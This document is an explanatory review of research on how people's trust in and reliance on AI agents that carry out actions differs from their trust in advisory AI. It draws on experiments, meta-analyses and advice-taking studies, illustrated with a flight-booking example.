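# How trust in AI agents that act differs from trust in AI systems that advise

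## What changes when an AI acts instead of advising?

Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and automation engineering who study trust in AI agents want to know how willing people are to leave a task to a machine, how much they leave to it in practice, and whether the machine's reliability justifies that. Most of their work on AI concerns advisory systems, which give information or a recommendation and leave the action to a person. Examples include a navigation app that proposes a route and software that marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray for a doctor to examine. An acting agent carries out the action itself, on the person's behalf.

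General-purpose agents built on language models are recent. They browse the web, read and write files, send emails and run commands on a user's computer. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave one of them, the open-source OpenClaw, to 20 students, and they remark that most research on trust has examined systems that recommend or inform. That seems true of AI but less true of automation in general, because autopilots and ships' navigation systems have acted for decades, and engineers have studied the crews who watch them. But those crews were trained to oversee machines that each had one job, whereas a language-model agent might book a hotel and then reorganise tax records for someone with no training.

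### One wrong date, two systems

A traveller in Dublin has a meeting in Lisbon on 9 June. She asks for the cheapest morning flight on 8/6, and the software reads the date the American way, as August 6.

Suppose the software only recommends, and it replies with a link to a €94 flight at 6:50 on Thursday 6 August. The traveler has to open the link, check the fare, enter her name and card number, and press a button. She may notice the word "August" at any of those steps. She may also miss it, because people do follow bad recommendations. But no flight is booked until she accepts. The point at which a person must accept or reject a proposal before it takes effect is called the decision checkpoint.

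Now suppose the software is an agent that has her card details. It makes the same mistake, finds the same flight and buys it. Without a decision checkpoint, her first chance to notice "August" comes after the purchase, in a confirmation email she may not open until she packs.

She also has something different to judge. The assistant gave her a proposal, with a date and a price, that she could check before spending anything. The agent gives her a finished purchase, and she will tend to judge it by the result, a €94 ticket to Lisbon. If she had been travelling on 6/6, the same way of reading dates would have produced the right ticket, and she would have seen no sign of a problem. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people judge a decision by its result more than the result justifies. A record of the agent's steps would help, but Pochampally and colleagues complain that current agents give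 users no structured log of what they did and why.

An agent's mistake also takes effect directly, whereas a wrong recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it. The wrong purchase has already taken €94 from her account, and whether she can get it back depends on the airline's fare rules. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports a similar example from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator that launched guidance on agents in January 2026. In that example, an agent books a medical appointment on the wrong date and so harms the patient's health.

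*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of changes an agent can make. It names erroneous actions and unauthorised actions as two resulting risks. Unauthorised action has hardly any counterpart in advice. If the traveller only wanted to know what flights cost, a recommendation would have done her no harm, whereas a purchase would have exceeded her permission even if the date were right. So the user of an agent must judge, as Pochampally and colleagues put it, whether the output is correct and also whether the agent should have taken the action at all.

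Responsibility for a mistake is also harder to assign when the agent acts. If she buys the August ticket herself on bad advice, the purchase is hers. If the agent buys it, she can blame the software, its maker can blame her ambiguous date, and the airline can say it sold the ticket that was ordered. She has delegated the task to the agent, along with the authority to carry it out. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), draws on organisation theory to argue that delegation redistributes responsibility without removing it. The delegate gets discretion within a bounded scope and remains open to supervision and correction. Offices keep track of these arrangements through job descriptions and line managers, but the traveller has only a settings page and terms of service. Mateescu denies that broad acceptance of a platform's generic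 conditions can authorise an agent to act. How people assign blame in such cases is a separate, empirical question.

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), an experiment with a shopping assistant, cites theoretical work arguing that an artificial agent's acting is more than a strong recommendation, because it changes how oversight and accountability work. A traveller who accepts every recommendation without reading it will end up with the same August ticket, and confirming it is only a formality for her. But unlike a traveller whose agent bought the ticket, she could have checked the date, and the airline can show that she confirmed it herself.

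### Trust, reliance and calibration

People use "trust" to mean both a feeling about a system and the act of using it. The research makes sense only if readers distinguish the two.

The most widely used definition of trust comes from work on people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", where being vulnerable means having something to lose. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to the trusting party, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Mayer and colleagues distinguish this willingness to take a risk from actually taking it.

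They also distinguish trust from predictability. People don't bring bad news to a boss who predictably punishes them for it. Similarly, a traveller who has learned that her agent always puts the month first in dates won't give it access to her calendar, because she can predict what it will do.

Their definition covers a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, so it may not apply to software. Some philosophers go further and argue that we can trust only people, since trust involves good will and commitments, and that we can only rely on a machine, as we rely on a chair. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later work on machines builds on, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a human being or a piece of automation. The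 philosophers' objection may well be right about friendship and promises, but it matters less for a study of whether travellers hand over their card details.

These two definitions differ slightly. Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. The traveller believes that the agent got her last six bookings right, feels comfortable leaving flights to it, intends to let it book the next one, and then does so. Lee and See define trust as the attitude, and they consider definitions based on willingness, like that of Mayer and colleagues, closer to the intention. The difference can affect what a questionnaire measures. A person might think equally well of an adviser and an agent but be less willing to let the agent act because she has more to lose.

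The distinction between trust and reliance is important when comparing AI that advises with AI that acts. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to a system whose conduct one cannot fully monitor or control. Reliance is what a person does when they follow the system's advice, let it act, or leave its work unchecked.

People can rely on a system they distrust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Outside control or a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. The traveller may use the booking agent because her employer has closed the travel desk, or because the fare is refundable for a day and she expects to check it tonight. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation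 and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance independently of trust.

The gap between trusting automation and depending on it appears to be wide. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that correlated the two and found that, on average, people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Lee and See report a more surprising result from a 1993 experiment. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. That scale measures a general disposition, so it is weak evidence about trust in a particular machine. And even if trust and dependence correlate weakly across people,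 one person may still rely on a system more as her trust in it grows. Lee and See do think that people tend to rely on automation they trust, but surveying people's attitudes is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

Trust is harder to observe when an AI acts than when it advises. A traveller who takes an AI's advice leaves a record when she clicks on the flight it recommended. If an agent books the flight for her, she may do nothing at all, and if she never opens the confirmation email, she could be trusting, busy or unaware that there was anything to check.

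Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and they link it to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

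Two refinements in their account matter for agents. Trust has good resolution when a real difference in capability produces a similar difference in trust. It has functional specificity when it attaches to the separate things a system does. The traveller's agent may be excellent at finding fares but unreliable with ambiguous dates, so she should let it search but check the date herself. If she trusts it equally with both tasks, she will be wrong about one of them. A vague overall impression was enough with an adviser, because she could inspect each proposal. If an agent buys without asking, she has to judge correctly beforehand which tasks to trust it with.

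She may also have less evidence on which to base her trust. Lee and See write that trust in automation can rest on performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A user who sees only finished purchases learns mostly about performance, and trust that rests on only one of these can be volatile.

### From warning light to autonomous agent

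The flight example compared a system that only advises with an agent that buys without asking, but many systems fall between the two. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to place them by dividing what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For the flight, these are collecting timetables and fares, ranking them, choosing the 6:50, and paying. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels of automation, one for each function.

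| System | Gathering | Analysing | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light | System | System, with a simple rule | Person | Person |
| Recommender | System | System | System proposes, person chooses | Person |
| Agent that asks first | System | System | System proposes, person approves | System, after a yes |
| Agent that acts unless vetoed | System | System | System, subject to veto | System, unless the person stops it in time |
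| Fully autonomous agent | System | System | System | System |

A dashboard light that comes on when oil pressure drops does some sensing and a little analysis, and the driver does the rest. A recommender goes further and proposes an action. The step from a recommender to an agent that asks before acting is smaller than it sounds, because in both cases a traveller booking a flight sees the flight and date and says yes or no. The agent then fills in the booking form for her, which saves her a chore but also removes several chances to notice that the month is wrong.

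The systems further down the table differ in what they do when they get no reply. If the proposal arrives while she is in a tunnel with no signal, the agent that asks first buys nothing, while the agent that acts unless vetoed waits ten minutes and then buys the August ticket. Engineers call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception, and they differ most for people who are not paying attention. The fully autonomous agent buys the ticket whether she has a signal or not.

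An agent can also carry out a choice that someone else has made. If the traveller tells it to buy one particular flight on 8 June at one particular fare, it has almost nothing left to select, but it can still make a mistake in the purchase, such as clicking on the row below. The August ticket came from an error at an earlier stage, when the agent misread her request, and a recommender can make that error just as easily. Letting an AI carry out the choice therefore adds a new source of errors and keeps the old ones.

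A single product can also fall in more than one row. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, students had OpenClaw compare three internship offers, which is advice, and also had it draft and send an email to a professor, which nobody can recall once it is sent. Calling OpenClaw an agent tells us little about either task. The four functions also describe who does what, but not how bad a mistake would be, so buying a refundable ticket and buying a non-refundable one fall in the same row. Parasuraman and colleagues treat reliability and the severity of an action's consequences as separate matters for a designer to weigh.

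### When a finding carries over

Advice and action are the ends of a range, so whether research on advice applies to agents depends on the finding. A finding carries over only if the conditions that produced it still hold when the system acts. Checking this means asking what the people in the study could see, what they could do about it, and when.

In some experiments, a person makes an estimate, sees advice and then revises the estimate. A common measure in these experiments is the weight of advice, which is how far the estimate moves towards the advice as a share of the original distance between them. This measure requires a first opinion and a chance to change it. A traveller whose agent asks before acting may have both. With a fully autonomous agent there is no second estimate, so the weight of advice can't be calculated. However, the beliefs about machine competence that people held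 in those experiments may still affect whether they hand over a task to an agent.

The *Royal Majesty* case applies only in part to a booking agent. The ship's navigation system was acting, it failed, and the people who could have corrected it did not, all of which can happen with a booking agent. But the ship had a crew on duty whose job included watching the course, and they still missed the error for a day. The traveller has no such duty and may not look at her ticket for weeks. Better training for watchkeepers, an obvious remedy on a ship, would not help her.

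## Do people trust an AI less when it acts than when it advises?

People usually trust an AI less when it acts than when it advises, but the size of the difference depends heavily on what the AI shows them beforehand and on whether researchers ask for opinions or watch behaviour. The most direct test gives the same people the same assistant in both roles, so that little changes except who carries out the choice.

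### One shopping assistant in two roles

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* reports a test in which 72 adults each used two versions of a chat assistant to complete three short tasks in a mock online shop. The recommending version suggested a product and, where relevant, a coupon and a delivery option, and the participant did all the clicking. The acting version put the product in the cart, applied the coupon, chose the delivery option and moved on to the review page, and the participant could undo or change any of these steps.

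The experimenters also divided the participants into two groups. One group saw only short messages about what the assistant suggested or had done. The other group also saw a brief reason and a preview of the assistant's planned steps. The acting version showed this preview but went ahead without waiting for permission.

After each task, participants rated their trust, control and unease. Software recorded how long they took and what they reversed, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. These are the averages per task:

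| Measure | Recommends, short messages | Acts, short messages | Recommends, with preview | Acts, with preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.97 | 3.61 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Perceived control | 4.59 | 4.03 | 4.68 | 4.83 |
| Unease | 3.72 | 4.44 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| Time in seconds | 177 | 150 | 180 | 150 |
| Tasks with an override | 33.3% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| Gaze shifts between chat and shop controls | 7.1 | 13.1 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

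With short messages, the assistant was faster but less welcome when it acted. In a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the order of the versions, acting lowered trust by 0.345 points and perceived control by 0.614 points, and raised unease by 0.753 points. It saved about 26 seconds, or 15% of the time. The share of tasks with an override rose from a third to somewhat over half, a smaller change than the rough tripling of the odds suggests.

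Participants who saw a preview trusted the acting version more than the recommending one. The interaction term, which measures how much the effect of acting differs between the two groups, was +0.960 for trust. Adding this to the original penalty gives −0.345 + 0.960 = +0.615. For perceived control, the same sum gives about +0.1, close to no difference. The preview hardly changed the effect of acting on unease. The interaction was only −0.090, too small to distinguish from chance, and acting still raised unease by about two thirds of a point.

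The paper describes every rating scale as running from 1 to 5, which makes an average of 5.12 impossible. The preview group's ratings of how well they understood the assistant also average more than 5. Perhaps the scale had more points than the paper states, or perhaps something went wrong when the experimenters processed the data. Because the reversal in trust depends on the 5.12, it seems reasonable to take the experiment as evidence that a preview can remove the trust penalty, but only as weak evidence that people trust an acting assistant more.

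The questionnaire helps to explain how people could report both more trust and more unease about the same assistant. The trust items covered whether participants trusted the assistant's choices, found it reliable, would rely on it for similar tasks and felt a need to double-check it. The unease items covered whether they worried that it might do something unwanted and whether they were comfortable delegating. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, the unease items measure it at least as well as the trust items do. The preview may have persuaded people that the assistant was competent without making them comfortable delegating to it. The experimenters suggest something similar, that people can understand and check what an agent does and still dislike delegating to it.

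### What an override means

Participants overrode the acting assistant's choices far more often than the recommending assistant's. But the two versions gave them different ways to disagree, so the gap may not mean that they trusted the acting assistant less.

Suppose a shopper wants the red kettle but the assistant picks a blue one. If the assistant only recommends the blue kettle, she puts the red one in her cart. If it adds the blue kettle to her cart itself, she has to take it out, and the software records an override. Her opinion of the assistant could be the same in both cases.

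The experimenters counted reversals such as removing an item from the cart, changing a coupon or switching the delivery option after a choice. They also counted replacing the product the assistant had suggested, so their figures may include some disagreement with recommendations. But a shopper has more to reverse when the assistant has already filled the cart, which could explain part of the rise from 33% to 57%. It would be fairer to compare how often the final order matched the assistant's proposal, since that means the same thing in both versions. The experimenters defined such a measure but used reversals as their main one.

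The preview results are another reason not to treat overrides as a sign of distrust. The preview raised trust in the acting version by about 1.5 points, but the share of tasks with an override barely changed, from 57% to 56%. If people had been overriding the assistant because they distrusted it, such a large rise in trust should have reduced the overrides. The experimenters mention several other motives, including fixing an error, adjusting a choice to taste and wanting to stay involved. They didn't vary how reliable the assistant was, so their results can't show whether the extra overrides improved the orders or whether people's trust matched the assistant's reliability.

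Eye movements are a better sign of checking. With short messages, participants looked back and forth between the chat and the shop's controls about 13 times per task when the assistant acted, compared with 7 times when it recommended. Not all of this difference is suspicion, because a cart that changes by itself attracts attention. With a preview, the number fell to about 9 when the assistant acted. Participants who had seen a preview also looked at the updated cart or controls 0.52 seconds after an action instead of 0.85, probably because they knew what to look for.

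The experiment's tasks ended at a review page, nobody paid, and every step was reversible. Consumers seem to care a lot about payment. According to *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, an article by the market research firm Forrester, many consumers are willing to let an agent recommend products and some are comfortable with it filling a cart, but the vast majority would not let it complete the payment. The experiment found a trust penalty for filling the cart, and the penalty for paying could well be larger.

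### Advisory and performative AI across many experiments

A single experiment with a mock shop can't show how general the penalty is. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combines 287 results from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. Each study compared how well people accepted an AI and a human doing the same job. Acceptance here includes both favourable attitudes and choices to use the AI, so it is broader than trust.

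They sorted the AI systems by role, using a distinction they trace partly to *Why are we averse towards algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020). An advisory algorithm gives recommendations that people can ignore. A performative one makes decisions and carries them out with little or no human intervention. Jussupow and her co-authors reviewed 84 experiments on algorithm aversion, which is people's reluctance to use algorithms in place of humans even when the algorithms perform better. They concluded that an algorithm's agency is one factor that affects this reluctance.

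Li and colleagues measured each result as the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation. Across all 287 results, the average was −0.150, a slight preference for humans. In a model that accounts for 21 other features of the AI, the task, the participants and the study, results were 0.335 lower for performative systems than for advisory ones.

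They translate this into advice for companies, writing that people are 9.36% more likely to accept advisory AI. It would be easy to take this to mean that if 50 of 100 customers would accept an AI that acts, then 55 or 59 would accept one that advises. The number means something else. It comes from a formula for the probability that a randomly chosen score from one group is higher than a randomly chosen score from another:

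probability = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the difference in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With d = 0.335, the probability that a randomly chosen response to advisory AI is more favourable than one to AI that acts is Φ(0.237), or about 59.4%. The 9.36 is the difference in percentage points between this probability and the 50% that two identical groups would give. The groups differ, but their responses overlap a great deal.

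The estimate also depends on what the model includes. When Li and colleagues looked at role alone, the difference was −0.171, about half as large, and the same formula gives a probability of about 55%. The estimate changes because the advisory and performative results mostly come from different studies of different tasks. If more of the performative studies involved medical decisions, for example, people's reluctance might have come from the medical setting rather than the AI's role. The model adjusts for several such differences, including privacy and moral relevance, but only for those the researchers coded. The shopping experiment avoids this problem because the same people did the same kinds of tasks with both versions.

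A second difficulty is that the outcome measures the AI relative to a human, so it can change when only people's opinion of the human changes. If people rated a human financial adviser 5.0 and an AI adviser 4.8, but a human fund manager 5.4 and an AI fund manager 4.8, the AI would trail the human by more as a manager than as an adviser, even though its own rating was the same in both roles. A comparison with a human travel agent is also of little use to the traveller with a flight to book, because she is deciding whether to let the AI agent buy the ticket or to buy it herself.

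The category of performative AI is also broad. It would include an AI that rejects a job application on its own, even though the applicant never delegated anything to it. In addition, 280 of the 287 results come from hypothetical scenarios, in which people responded to a description of an AI. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence of how people react to the idea of an AI that acts.

### Asking an AI and letting it act

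A more recent experiment on chatbots that give personal advice compared trust in advising and acting, using the same people and the same tasks. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the United States and Britain how three AI advisors answered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers then described six new situations, of which three were personal, such as apologising to someone, and three affected other people, such as screening job candidates. For each situation, participants chose which advisor they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They could also answer "none of them".

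Participants refused all three advisors in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting. The gap of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.8 to 32.2) is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the situations were identical, task difficulty can't explain it. The gap may still be somewhat inflated, since participants answered both questions about each situation and may have felt they should be more careful about the second.

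A third role, in which the advisor drafts a message for the participant to review, had a refusal rate of 27%. The drafting questions used different situations (replies to friends who wanted advice), so part of the difference from the other two roles may come from the situations rather than from drafting being a midpoint between advising and acting.

Surprisingly, participants were about as unwilling to let an AI act in personal matters (37%) as in matters that affected other people (40%). Park and colleagues also measured how strongly each participant favoured one value over another, such as kindness over achievement. People with stronger priorities were more likely to refuse an advisor for consulting or drafting, but there was no clear relationship for acting. This may mean that letting an AI act puts off even people with no strong views on the matter, though the analysis was exploratory.

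Park and colleagues also found that when participants read advice on the dilemmas, they most often chose an advisor that argued from the participants' own values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of the time). This makes some sense for advice, since an advisor who disagrees can point out something new and is easy to ignore. The preference for disagreement disappeared in the later questions. People might want an AI that acts for them to agree with them, but that can't fully explain the change, because the preference had already disappeared when participants considered consulting the advisors on new situations.

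Participants were willing to let one of the advisors act in 62% of the choices, even though they hadn't seen any of the advisors act and didn't know what the advisors would do in the new situations. These answers concern willingness, and nobody had to face the consequences of a choice.

### The preferred mode and the profitable one

People may behave differently with real money and a real agent than when they answer questions about hypothetical ones. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three for a bonus that averaged $4.50. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so a good trade left both sides better off. Each player knew only their own values.

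Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Advisor proposed a move that the player could accept, change or ignore. The Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. On every turn, players could choose whether to use the help.

Afterwards, 44% of the players said they would choose the Advisor for future games, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no AI. One player who liked the Advisor wrote, "I still have full control." A player who liked the Delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

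The players' behavior during the games was much less lopsided than their survey answers. They used the Advisor for 54.9% of their trade offers and the Delegate for 48.5%. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they used the Advisor 28.5% of the time and the Delegate 26.4%. Both sets of numbers can be right because the survey question forced people to choose one option, so a slight preference for the Advisor counted as much as a strong one.

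Asking the Advisor for help is also a weaker form of reliance than using the Delegate, because the player could still edit the offer. Of the players who asked the Advisor for an offer, 70.6% sent it unchanged. If that share holds across turns, players sent an unedited AI offer on roughly 39% of their proposal turns in the Advisor games, compared with 48.5% in the Delegate games. On this rough estimate, people left offers entirely to the AI more often with the Delegate, even though fewer of them said they wanted that mode. Some may have wanted the Delegate's help and put up with being unable to edit its offers.

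The mode participants preferred was apparently not the most profitable, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Zhu and colleagues measured the value a group gained from trading as a share of the maximum possible. In an earlier study, groups of humans without AI had reached 0.537. Access to the Delegate added 0.084, the Coach 0.026 and the Advisor 0.006. The Delegate's gain has a p-value of 0.033 on its own, but correcting for the three tests raises it to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each test compared one mode with the earlier human games, so it remains unclear whether the Delegate did better than the Advisor.

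The comparison also put the Advisor at a disadvantage. The model took about 10 seconds to respond, and players had 60 seconds for each proposal turn. Players using the Advisor had to read and consider its proposal in the remaining time, whereas the Delegate made the move for them.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the Delegate did better because it bypassed human judgement, while players with an Advisor ignored good offers or made them more cautious. About half of the edits did make the trade smaller. But in their data, AI-assisted offers that led to a trade created nearly the same value in both conditions, about 3.2 units in the Advisor games and 3.3 in the Delegate games. The difference was larger for offers that players made without help, at 2.7 units in the Advisor games and 3.1 in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the Delegate's offers may have improved everyone's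 bargaining, or that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a Delegate.

Preferring the Advisor was sensible. The researchers deliberately did not tell players that the AI bargained better than people do, and someone who doesn't know how good an agent is has reason to keep a veto, even if she would have earned more without one.

### How much people want to hand over

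People often want something between an AI that only advises and one that acts entirely on its own. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *From Whether to How Much*, offered 272 people different degrees of delegation in 23 everyday situations, and they chose partial delegation most often. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of an agent. Many were happy for the AI to do much of the work as long as they stayed involved or had the final say.

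Respondents also wanted more automation for travel and communication than for health and professional work. Those who trusted the agent more or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who thought it would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less. A person who trusts an agent may still decline to let it write a birthday message because she wants to write it herself. Studies that treat every refusal to delegate as distrust will therefore overestimate how much trust drops when an AI acts instead of advising.

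The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* summarises a survey of more than a thousand people in several regions of the world. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medical care, even if this made the systems slower. This preference doesn't show whether people read the approval prompts they get.

Commercial surveys can be much more favorable. Chain Store Age's *Accenture*, a trade-press report on the consultancy's survey of more than 25,000 consumers, says that 74% would trust an AI agent over their best friend to buy something for them. That is hard to reconcile with Forrester's finding that most people stop short of payment. But the two surveys asked different questions, and neither observed actual payments. People may also have little trust in their best friend's shopping, which would make the Accenture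 comparison a low bar. Accenture also has a commercial interest in companies adopting AI.

### When the trust penalty appears and when it disappears

The penalty is most consistent when people judge an agent before seeing what it will do, as Park's participants and nearly everyone in the meta-analysis did. In the shop, it appeared when the assistant gave only short messages and disappeared from the trust ratings when people could read its plan. The kind of information people get seems to matter. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from explaining how an AI works, although only seven of their results bear on this. A preview would tell a traveller that a booking agent was about to buy a ticket for August, which an explanation of its algorithm wouldn't do.

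Evidence of competence may also help. In the meta-analysis, people were more accepting of an AI they saw as more capable than a human, by 0.475 standard deviations, compared with a penalty of 0.335 for acting. This suggests that a good enough agent could overcome the penalty, if the two effects add up. But people may want more than competence from an agent. Pathak and Bansal, in *AI as decision aid or delegated agent*, found that people's intention to adopt AI as a decision aid depended on cognitive and affective trust, roughly their beliefs about it and their feelings towards it. Their intention to adopt it as a delegated agent also depended on a third kind, which Pathak and Bansal call social trust. Some people also come to regret having delegated a task, which Pochampally and colleagues call delegation regret.

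The penalty is harder to find in experiments that observed behaviour. The bargainers used an agent they couldn't veto almost as often as an adviser, and the shoppers watched the acting assistant more closely and reversed more of its steps. Neither result shows people refusing to rely on an AI because it acts. However, these experiments had low stakes, with chips and unpaid shopping carts, while the hypothetical ones asked about apologies and job applications. People may have been more relaxed in the observed experiments because they had an agent in front of them, or because they had little to lose. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to let people use an agent for something that matters to them, with their own money and no undo button.

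## Do findings on advice-taking apply to agents that act?

Some findings on advice-taking, especially those about how people judge an adviser's competence, probably apply to agents, because people need the same judgement to decide whether to hand over a task. Findings about how far people shift their opinions mostly don't apply, because when an agent acts alone, its user has no opinion to revise. The best-known experiments on people's reluctance to use algorithms resemble delegation more than advice, since participants had to commit to an algorithm's forecasts without a veto.

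Applying findings on advice-taking to agents that act is extrapolation, because researchers did not collect this evidence with agents in mind. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of about 120 articles, explicitly excludes AI that acts on its own and AI that acts until a human overrides it.

### How psychologists measure advice-taking

The experiments in which people revise an estimate after seeing advice follow a procedure called the judge-advisor system. The participant is the "judge", and the adviser can be a person, a group or an algorithm. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes a typical example in which students guessed the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls. The students saw someone else's answer whether they wanted it or not and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

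Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a traveller guesses that a hotel room in Lisbon costs €100 a night. An app estimates €160, and she changes her guess to €124. She has moved €24 of the €60 gap between her guess and the app's estimate, so the weight of advice is 24/60 = 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the app, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

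The formula fails if the app also says €100. The denominator is then zero and the weight is undefined, even if the agreement made her much more confident. The formula is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the app says €102 and she rounds up to €105, the weight is 2.5. If she lowers her guess to €90 in response to the €160, the weight is about −0.17.

Researchers usually replace negative weights with 0 and weights above 1 with 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that replacing negative weights with 0 treats a person who moved away from the advice as if she had ignored it, which raises the average. Such cases are rare, though, perhaps less than 5% of the total.

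A bigger problem is that an average weight may not describe anyone. If six people in ten ignore the advice and four adopt it, the average is 0.4, although no one moved 40% of the way. Himmelstein (2022) found a somewhat similar pattern when reanalysing several advice studies. The weights clustered around three values, because people tended to keep their own estimate, adopt the adviser's or settle halfway between the two. In his model, a person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move.

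*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026 by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied this kind of model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised, and they relatively rarely adopted advice in full. But responses varied a great deal between studies and between individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Groups can differ in how much weight they give advice because they use these strategies at different rates. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants gave advice more weight than German participants did, mainly because they averaged more often.

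### Too little weight on advice

People usually move less than halfway towards advice. Bailey and colleagues combined 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, and found that people moved 39% of the way on average. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two independent estimates can cancel out their errors. If the room in Lisbon really costs €130, the traveller's €100 is too low, the app's €160 is too high, and the average is exactly right. Errors don't always cancel like this, but averaging two independent, unbiased and equally accurate estimates cuts the typical error by about 29% (1 − 1/√2). Psychologists call people's failure to move far enough towards the advice egocentric discounting.

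People discount advice less in some settings outside the laboratory. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied 49 contestants on a Norwegian television show who estimated quantities, such as how far a cow walks in a day, for prizes of up to about $10,000. The contestants could ask for advice three times per show, and they gave it an average weight of 0.58. The high stakes may have contributed, but the contestants had also requested the advice, and the questions were hard. Some of the advice was the average answer of hundreds or thousands of viewers, which should get more than half the weight.

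To discount advice, a person needs a first estimate, a numerical scale and a chance to average their estimate with the advice. An agent that acts alone provides none of these. A traveller who tells her agent to book a hotel near the conference may never have had a price in mind. Even if she has a first opinion, she may not be able to average it with the agent's choice, for example if she wants a hotel in the old town and the agent picks one by the airport.

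When an agent asks before acting, the user can usually only accept, reject or edit its proposal. A few tasks have a scale, so a user could, for example, tell an investment agent to move €4,000 into a fund instead of the €10,000 it proposed, and a researcher could calculate a weight of advice from that. But most tasks people delegate to agents, such as sending an email or choosing a supplier, have no such scale, and either the user's choice or the agent's takes effect.

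Delegation is therefore closer to choosing between two estimates than to averaging them, so it loses the benefit of averaging. Suppose the traveller's price estimates are always €30 too low and her agent's are always €30 too high. Averaging the two each time cancels the errors, but if she makes half of the estimates herself and leaves the rest to the agent, every estimate is still off by €30. Delegating 40% of tasks and giving advice a weight of 0.4 may be described by the same number, but delegating gives none of the protection from error that averaging does.

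The benchmark of 0.5 doesn't apply to agents that act either. If an agent is better than a person at finding fares, and nothing else matters, she should delegate every fare search to it. Someone who delegates half of her tasks could be deciding correctly every time or wrongly every time.

Making a first estimate and then getting advice also helps people make better estimates later, a benefit that an agent's user may lose. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had participants estimate the distances between European capitals. People who received advice, particularly good advice, got better at first estimates of later distances. A traveller who guesses hotel prices and then checks an app will gradually learn what hotels cost. If she leaves the booking to an agent, she may not learn this, and she may then find it harder to notice when the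 agent overpays. This is an inference, because the experiments compared people who received advice with people who received none, and no participants delegated their estimates.

### Good advisers and bad ones

People give more weight to advisers who seem competent. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high-quality advice. The difference between low and neutral was not statistically reliable. Of the features that the researchers examined together, including age, gender and culture, only this description independently predicted the overall weight, while the actual accuracy of the advice did not.

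This finding may well carry over to agents that act, because it depends only on people having some idea of the adviser's quality before they decide. A traveller can judge an agent's quality from reviews, its maker's claims or its last six bookings.

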